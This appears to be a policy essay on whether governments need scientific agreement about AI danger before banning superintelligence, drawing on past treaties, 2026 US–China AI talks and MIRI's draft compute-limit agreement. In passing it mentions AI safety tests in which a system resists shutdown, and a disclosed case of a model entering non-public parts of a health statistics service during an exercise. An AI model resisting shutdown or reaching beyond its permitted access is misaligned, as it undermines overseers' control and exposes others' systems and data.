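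These results do not show whether the sceptics of 2023 have changed their minds, because the organisers picked those sceptics for their low estimates and LEAP's superforecasters are a different group. Most of the 2023 questions will not have final answers until 2030, and people may argue about the answers even then. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong complained that the criteria for the question about self-copying AI were unclear. On one reading, a leading model that runs on specialised hardware would have to do the work of a whole team of engineers, which is much harder than the other criteria. Such a dispute would matter a good deal if a treaty used this kind of question as a trigger.

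The panel's latest survey round also gives governments reasons to want AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. A government that took both forecasts seriously would have more reason to fear AI, but it would also give up more by stopping it.

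Individuals have changed their minds more than the panel has. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

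The researcher Ege Erdil had access to the same results but expected a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the automation of all work. But both forecasts are about speed, and progress on many AI abilities was only a weak crux for the participants in 2023.

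## Past treaties and how much scientific agreement they needed

Governments accepted binding limits to protect the ozone layer while scientists were still arguing about the damage, so a ban on superintelligence may not have to wait for scientific agreement. That wait could be long, because specialists still disagree after months of debate about whether AI could cause human extinction. Agreement may not be enough either. Governments have never accepted binding limits on every large country's greenhouse gas emissions, although climate science is now much firmer than ozone science was when they agreed to protect the ozone layer.

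The best-known theory of how experts bring governments together comes from the political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the subject. Haas defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Such a network influences governments in several steps.

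1. Officials face a technical problem they don't understand, and how well their policy works depends on what other governments do.
2. They ask specialists to explain it. The specialists' explanation shapes what the officials think their country's interests are.
3. Some of the specialists gain influence inside ministries and international organisations, so their views outlast the first round of advice.
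4. Members of the network in other countries give similar advice, and the governments' policies move closer together.

The theory explains how agreement spreads from experts to governments, but not how the experts come to agree. By definition, an epistemic community already shares its main beliefs about causes. AI researchers as a whole don't seem to, since the podcast guests' disagreements were most often about what causes what. A smaller network that expects catastrophe could qualify, but so could a network of engineers who expect to keep AI under control, and the two would advise governments differently.

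Haas accepted that power limits what experts can achieve. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War. Haas concluded from that study that experts could agree only on matters well away from political fights.

Radoslav Dimitrov, another political scientist, asked which kinds of knowledge matter. In work published in 2003 and 2006, he distinguished between knowledge of a problem's extent, causes, and harm. He compared problems that led to treaties, such as ozone loss, with problems that did not, such as deforestation and the decline of coral reefs. He found that reliable knowledge of cross-border harm mattered most, because governments need it to work out what they would gain from a treaty. They could agree to a treaty with much weaker knowledge of the problem's extent and causes.

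If Dimitrov is right, many AI safety tests supply the less useful kinds of knowledge. A test in which a system resists shutdown helps show how common the behaviour is and perhaps why it happens. It provides little evidence about whether a system built in one country could kill people in another, which is what sceptics doubt.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. When negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987, they knew that a thinner ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light and cause more skin cancer, whichever country had released the gases. They did not know what was causing the Antarctic loss, and measurements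 had not established that ozone was declining worldwide. Computer models predicted a decline, but their forecasts had changed several times.

This fits Dimitrov's account well, since the harm was clearer than the extent or the cause. The negotiators still produced a strong treaty. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and gave developing countries ten extra years. It also allowed the parties to deepen the cuts by a two-thirds vote that would bind them all, so they could respond to new science without negotiating another treaty.

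Aircraft measurements in the weeks around the signing linked the hole to chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996. The ozone layer is now recovering. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992.

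Scientific evidence was only part of the reason for the Montreal Protocol. The United States pushed hardest for the treaty, and American officials estimated that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer (Sunstein 2008, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). Even if their forecast of the benefits had been a hundred times too high, the benefits would still have exceeded the costs. Sunstein points out that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone.

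Substitutes kept down the cost of phasing out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop replacements in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Poorer countries had less to gain from paying for replacements, and China and India joined only after richer governments agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover the extra costs.

### Climate and forests

Governments agree more about the science of climate change than they did about ozone in 1987. Their delegates approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, and in 2021 they approved a statement that humans have unequivocally warmed the planet. But the panel still puts the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at anywhere from 2.5 to 4 °C, and nobody knows exactly where the tipping points are. Uncertainty of that second kind led the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's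 experiments to fail.

The treaties are much weaker. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for rich countries. Before the final talks, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any deal that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that it would have cost the country about $325 billion and brought it benefits of only $12 billion.

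Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target and must report on its progress, but it faces no penalty for missing the target. This design allowed President Obama to join without asking for the Senate's approval, which it would have refused. President Trump took the United States out in 2020, President Biden rejoined, and Trump took it out again in January 2026.

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* attributes the contrast partly to these American calculations and partly to the different payoffs of the two agreements. Daniel Magraw, a lawyer who replied to Sunstein, objected that the comparison plays down how different the problems are. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, whereas almost every business and household used fossil fuels. This objection gives another reason why governments with better evidence reached a weaker deal, so it doesn't support the idea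 that scientific agreement is enough.

Forests are the most useful case for Dimitrov, because governments tried to negotiate a treaty and failed. Rich countries wanted a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused, insisting that their forests were a national resource. The governments settled for a document titled a "non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles". Later talks also ended without a binding treaty.

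Governments had reasonable figures on how much forest was disappearing and knew that farming and logging were major causes. They had much less reliable knowledge of how deforestation in one country affected others, and Dimitrov argues that this is why they saw little to gain from a treaty. However, scientists already knew in 1992 that clearing forests releases carbon dioxide, which warms every country. A simpler explanation is that the countries with tropical forests would have borne most of the cost, and nobody offered to pay them enough. *The role of expertise in governance processes*, which draws lessons for forests from ozone and climate, treats national interests and sovereignty as at least as important as claims to knowledge.

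### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, inspectors would search for secret ones, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then work out the controls. It also wanted to keep its veto.

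The commission's scientific committee, which included Soviet experts, reported unanimously that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. The problem was the order of the steps. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check for cheating. Each government would have had to trust the other during the transition, which is the kind of commitment problem Fearon described.

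The shared aim may also have been partly for show. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb, and he did not pause it for the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Negotiators had more success with nuclear tests, partly by leaving out what they could not agree on. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and jointly designed a network of about 180 monitoring posts. Soon afterwards, American data suggested that underground explosions would be harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and Soviet negotiators resisted reopening the question. By early 1963, the United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

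The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. Underground tests continued, and leaving them out of the ban let the negotiators avoid the scientific dispute over detecting them. Scientists also disagreed about how many people the small doses of radiation from fallout would kill. The negotiators didn't need to settle that dispute, because fallout had alarmed the public in many countries, people already wanted the tests to stop, and both governments could keep testing underground.

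The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 depended even less on science. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries, West Germany in particular, from getting the bomb. Countries that gave up the option of building one accepted international inspections. In return, they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate about disarmament. Many of them already had American or Soviet protection. Almost every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

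Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an epistemic community of American experts played a key role in creating the superpowers' shared idea of nuclear arms control. These experts had no war between nuclear-armed countries to study, so they relied on theories and models, as people who study superintelligence do now. Adler describes them as several factions with enough in common to oppose the same rivals, which is encouraging for AI researchers who disagree about the size of the risk but want similar precautions. However, the nuclear strategists had an advantage over AI researchers because people had already seen what a bomb did to Hiroshima.

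### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or keeping biological weapons, but it includes no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

Governments then tried to add a way to check compliance. A group of their experts studied 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that some, used together, could help. Negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had produced a text of about 200 pages that provided for declarations of relevant laboratories and visits to them. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and a laboratory can remove the evidence before a visit. They also said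 it would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defence research.

Both sides agreed that biological weapons were terrible, but they disagreed about whether imperfect inspections would deter cheating. Many other governments thought they would. Inspections would also have burdened the United States most, because it had the largest biotechnology industry. By contrast, governments agreed on a chemical weapons treaty with intrusive inspections in 1993, after the chemical industry had helped to design rules it could accept.

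### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Covid-19 gave every government direct experience of harm that crosses borders. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports that in a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Poland. The United States was leaving the WHO, and its health secretary sent the meeting a video urging other countries to treat the withdrawal as a wake-up call.

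The governments had postponed the hardest question, which was how to share pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. No country can sign the agreement until governments adopt an annex on this, and 60 countries must then ratify it before it takes effect, according to the Irish Times' *More than 120 countries back treaty to share vaccines in pandemics* (2025).

Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and drug companies would share some of the resulting vaccines and treatments. Each side wants a guarantee of what it will receive. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. Under the African countries' model, each country or region would keep control of its samples and data, and companies would accept binding obligations before getting access. The European Union prefers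 to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different conditions for different users.

In September 2026, nearly every regional group at the talks called for standard contracts with manufacturers, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. She writes that the EU opposes such contracts, but Buder notes that the EU's own model includes binding contracts, and that the EU objects to terms that apply in full from the earliest stages of research. The EU argues that such terms would slow research and encourage companies to bypass the system.

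The two sides do disagree about one relevant fact, which is how easily companies could get the genetic sequences elsewhere. If that were easy, countries that find a new virus would have little to bargain with. Speaking for its region in November, Pakistan replied that "availability somewhere" isn't the same as timely and traceable access under agreed rules (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

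Governments agree on the danger but still have not agreed on the annex. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it. That September, national leaders adopted a UN declaration on pandemics. The draft, United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), described the world as "still insufficiently prepared" and called for the annex to be finished. The next round of talks also ended without an annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, gives May 2027 as the target.

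Manheim blamed the agreement's weakness on the lack of a shared goal. That may be true of the main text, but the negotiators of the annex know fairly well what they want and have not agreed on who gets what. Governments that wanted to share the benefits of AI under a treaty could face the same difficulty, even if they all agreed about the danger.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares agreement on facts, mainly about the danger, with the strength of each deal.

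| Case | Agreement on the facts | Strength of the deal | What mainly decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | Partial; the harm was clearer than the extent or cause | Strong; binding cuts and trade restrictions | Low cost compared with the benefits; likely substitutes |
| Ozone, 1990–92 | High | Very strong; an end to CFC production | New evidence, substitutes and payments to poorer countries |
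| Climate, 2015 | High on the cause, lower on the damage | Weak; governments set their own targets | Cost and American domestic politics |
| Forests, 1992 | High on the loss, low on harm across borders | None binding | Distribution of costs; sovereignty |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | High on the bomb's power and on whether control was feasible | No deal | Verification and distrust over who would disarm first |
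| Partial test ban, 1963 | Partial; disputes over fallout and detecting underground tests | Strong but narrow | Each side could verify it from outside |
| Non-proliferation, 1968 | High, and hardly in dispute | Fairly strong, but unequal | Superpower interests, inspections and benefits for those who gave up the bomb |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | High on the danger, low on whether inspections would work | No deal | Doubts about verification; cost to industry and defence |
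| Pandemic Agreement, December 2026 | High | Weak, and not yet open for signature | Distribution of vaccines and control of data |

Governments made strong deals in 1963 and 1987 despite unsettled scientific questions, and weak ones on climate and pandemics despite broad agreement about the danger. Full agreement on facts was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, though some agreement probably was necessary. No government in Montreal thought the risk to the ozone layer was zero, and the Americans needed only a modest probability of harm to justify such a cheap precaution. The cross-border harm that Dimitrov discusses also seems necessary but not sufficient, since it was present on climate and pandemics too and did not produce strong treaties.

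In two of the cases, the most important facts were about whether compliance with a treaty could be verified. The Americans doubted that inspectors could detect underground tests or hidden biological weapons, and agreement about the danger would not have resolved that doubt. Likewise, people briefed only on the risk of extinction from AI would not learn whether compliance with an AI treaty could be verified.

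These cases can't establish a general law. They are famous, they differ in many ways, and it is easy to pick the decisive cause once the outcome is known. The ratings also depend on the date, since the ozone treaty looks much stronger in 1992 than in 1987. Governments also don't always say what they believe. When President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, he cited both economic cost and incomplete climate science, and we can't tell from his statement whether better science would have changed his mind. The wider research has a similar weakness. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most studies of epistemic communities focus narrowly on groups of scientists and examine single cases.

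### Whether interests came before the science

A rival school holds that governments work out what a treaty would cost them and then cite whatever science suits their position. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, developed a version of this view for ozone and acid rain. They expected a country to push for a treaty if pollution hurt it badly and was cheap to cut, and to hold back if the reverse was true.

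Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States led on ozone but resisted binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant on ozone but supported limits on greenhouse gases. Both countries had excellent scientists who read the same journals, so if expert advice had decided their positions, they should have been on the same side both times. Britain had a large CFC producer, ICI, which expected to lose sales.

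Haas's theory does better at explaining changes over time. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. The scientific panel reported on 15 March that ozone was already declining, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The cost of substitutes can hardly have changed in those three weeks, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal. Britain's government also changed sides that year and began to call for much deeper cuts.

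A defender of the interest-based view could reply that DuPont led its competitors in developing substitutes and would gain from a ban. That probably explains why the company could give way so easily, but not the timing, because DuPont had the same advantage when its chairman wrote the letter.

The two accounts also overlap more than the dispute suggests. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) sorts theories of international cooperation by which of the three they emphasise, but a government often needs knowledge to calculate its interests. The American estimate of $3.6 trillion in benefits came from scientists' forecasts of cancer. Dimitrov gives knowledge of harm the same role. On this reading, science changed ozone policy by altering a calculation that already strongly favoured action or came close to favouring it. The costs of acting on climate change are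 far higher, and in the United States climate science hasn't overcome them.

A ban on superintelligence would be expensive, like a climate treaty. It would resemble the ozone treaty only for a government that thought disaster was nearly certain, because that government would hold back from building superintelligence whatever its rivals did, as in the earlier example of a race. A government that thought the risk was lower would be closer to the Senate's position on Kyoto.

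## Talks between governments on AI

Governments have been discussing the dangers of advanced AI since 2023, so there is now a small record of how they respond to expert warnings. In November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories, which included the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their agreement on the facts was limited, because they accepted that a catastrophe was possible without saying how likely it was.

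### Attempts to build a shared evidence base

The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers.

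The experts said they still disagreed on questions large and small, including whether humans could lose control of AI. Some thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but considered it serious enough to deserve attention. This gave governments an agreed description of the disagreement, which is useful, but they could not learn from it which side to believe. When the second edition came out in February 2026, the United States declined to back it.

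The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members report every year on non-military AI, and they may describe the evidence but not prescribe policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach by the UN.

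In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The panel also described an "evidence challenge": governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but if they wait until the evidence is clear, they may act too late. They would face this risk if they waited for the long run of test results that would lead Ana and Ben to agree.

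Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's two chairs, who stressed different things. Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Almost anyone could accept that, including the sceptics in the 2023 debate. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, said that the forces driving AI forward are not the ones that will deliver its benefits. Her complaint is more about companies and incentives than about extinction. Bengio leads both projects, so a minister should not treat the two projects' warnings as independent evidence.

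The panel timed the report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The panel hoped to give governments a common scientific starting point. The UN designed the dialogue for discussion, not negotiating binding rules. The next one is due in New York in May 2027.

### Whether governments will trust the panel

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the main difficulty for the UN's AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. If governments control a scientific body, nobody trusts its science, but if they have no part in it, they may ignore its findings. The UN climate panel handles this by letting governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence. A full cycle takes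 six or seven years, which would be far too slow for AI.

The AI panel reports annually and has much weaker ties to governments than the climate panel does. Developing countries wanted some link between governments and the AI panel, and more say in choosing its members, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments then adopted a vague founding resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its rules. The climate panel sets its rules in a meeting of all its member countries.

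Independence makes the AI panel faster and probably more candid, but it is a drawback for a treaty. A government whose delegates have approved a climate summary line by line can't easily claim later that the science is wrong. No government has committed itself to the AI panel's findings in that way, so any of them can praise the report and later disregard it.

Nearly all governments agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but according to Oweke, four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American ones. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses.

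Such ties give a doubtful official a reason to treat the panel's warning as weak evidence, just as Ana discounted experts who she thought would warn of danger in any case. More reports from the same panel would not remove that doubt. The ties don't show that the panel's conclusions are wrong, and it is not obvious which way they would bias them, because someone with a stake in an AI company might play down the danger or exaggerate how powerful the technology is.

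### Who declined to sign

Several governments have refused to sign statements at the summits that followed Bletchley, for different reasons. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Counting both governments as unpersuaded by the experts would miss that the United States wanted less regulation than the declaration implied, while Britain wanted it to treat security more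 seriously.

The United States did sign a voluntary declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China, Britain and more than 80 others. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The American position had hardly changed since Paris, which suggests that signatures depend at least as much on a text's terms as on governments' beliefs about the danger.

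### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before President Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

President Trump's administration took up the subject again in 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described this as a way to communicate, nothing like a treaty. The US trade representative kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although they were the issue China had most consistently wanted to reopen.

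Four days later Xi arrived at the White House. Trump had just written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China also held this position, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). He added that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. Xi, however, said publicly that the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

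The two governments nevertheless agreed at the summit to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the agreement does not mean that the two leaders have discussed the machine MIRI fears or agreed about it.

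American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue's purpose. Kratsios wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 29 September Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and all its other rivals, and that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

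Bessent was more positive in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. But he warned that "our interests will not always coincide" and that the two countries' approaches would not always converge.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said he would not allow strong regulation.

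The next day Bessent described a further understanding, on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says in one place that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The difference is large, because an AI system that picks targets for a small drone on its own might break the first rule but not the second.

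### What each step required

The table compares the American and Chinese steps of autumn 2026 by what each government had to accept and what remains undefined or unpublished.

| Step | What both governments had to accept | What is undefined or not public |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | That talking about risks and benefits is worthwhile | Whether it will lead to any commitments |
| Incident channel, September | That an AI incident could cause a dangerous misunderstanding | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what happens after an alert |
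| "Minimum guardrails", November | That some safeguards are desirable | What the safeguards are |
| Military understanding, November | That AI should not launch major military action alone | What counts as major or as human involvement, and how anyone would check |

None of these steps required the two governments to agree on how dangerous AI is, and neither agreed to slow AI development. Trump has called the fear that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", according to KSL, yet his administration proposed the incident channel. A government that doesn't expect AI to cause a catastrophe still wants to avoid mistaking another country's malfunctioning AI for an attack, and to keep its generals in charge of its weapons.

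That helps explain why the two governments could agree on these steps, and why the steps are weak evidence for or against MIRI's claim. Trump regards the danger as a hoax, so he has not accepted the facts that MIRI thinks would change his mind, and we cannot infer from his refusal to limit AI what a convinced president would do. His refusal does show that hearing the warning isn't always enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Trump rejected joint governance with Xi six days later.

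Amodei's own actions are closer to a test of what people do once they accept the danger. That month he announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI, as MIRI would hope. But ABC News reports that Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead and endanger American security. His position resembles that of a government in the assurance game. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly for competing that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

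### Why the missing threshold matters

The value of an incident channel depends on details that the two governments have not published. In an invented example, a Chinese AI system breaks into an American power company's network, and American officials think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If it was an accident, they would put the chance of Beijing warning them before they noticed at 60%. If it was an attack, they would put that chance at only 6%, because a warning would help them stop it. An early warning is therefore ten times as likely after an accident as after an attack, so receiving one raises their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to 91%.

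If no early warning came, the chance that the break-in was an accident would fall to 30%, because there would be none in 40% of accidents and 94% of attacks. But Beijing might have stayed silent only because it thought the break-in too minor to report. Unless the two governments had agreed on which incidents to report, the Americans would not know whether to expect a warning, and a channel meant to calm fears could sometimes increase them.

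Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes, he wrote that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still misread a technical event as an attack. Real incidents would be hard to classify. For example, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether a similar incident in China would qualify for an alert.

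The governments may have agreed on a threshold in private. Secrecy could help, since publishing the threshold would show each side's critics exactly what their government had promised to reveal. The military understanding is harder to defend this way. Outsiders could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, which made the 1963 test ban possible. But they can't see whether an officer reviewed an AI system's recommendation or approved it without review, so each government would have to take the other's word.

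### First steps or a substitute for limits

The hopeful reading is that modest cooperation now will make larger agreements possible later. Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, call for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing in the full title of their 2026 article, *Before the first AI crisis*. ABC News reports that Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, thinks the September summit emphasized working-level contacts to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder this.

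The Cold War offers some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later. However, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments and could have caused both agreements, so the hotline may not have helped to produce the treaty. Washington and Beijing have had no comparable scare over AI, and their 2024 talks stopped after one round.

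A more sceptical reading is that the talks let governments look responsible while they carry on racing to develop AI. According to KSL, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. A dialogue lets an administration show anxious voters that it is doing something, without burdening its companies. Trump and Kratsios both ruled out joint governance within days of the agreement, which fits this reading well.

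The new chip restrictions also seem to fit it, but they are weaker evidence. They came amid spying allegations involving the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so they may have had little to do with the AI talks. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding. He also said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China could reasonably conclude that the United States intends to stay ahead, which would make an American promise to hold back harder to believe.

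Both readings could be right, since Bessent may see the channel as a beginning while Kratsios sees it as the limit. The readings could be distinguished by whether later steps require larger concessions. Exchanging testing methods would reveal something about each country's models, and letting outsiders check how armed forces use AI would reveal much more. So far, neither government has announced that it will give up anything it wanted to keep.

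The next opportunity is the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says that Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "supporting super intelligence" among the themes, but Stan reports that the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two leaders also have trade issues to settle, including tariff cuts and a truce that lasts until 10 January, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

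## Designing an AI treaty for parties who go on disagreeing

The American and Chinese governments were able to agree on a dialogue and an incident channel in 2026 because neither had to give anything up. A treaty against superintelligence would require both to give up a great deal, and they may well still disagree about the danger when they negotiate it. Its designers therefore need to know which parts depend on a shared view of the danger, and whether other arrangements could replace those parts.

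### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), is the most detailed proposal. The draft agreement has fifteen articles, with a precedent for almost every one. The United States and China would lead the agreement and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the rules.

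The main rule limits how many arithmetic operations developers may use to train an AI system. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Below 10²², anyone could train freely. Some companies had already exceeded the upper limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

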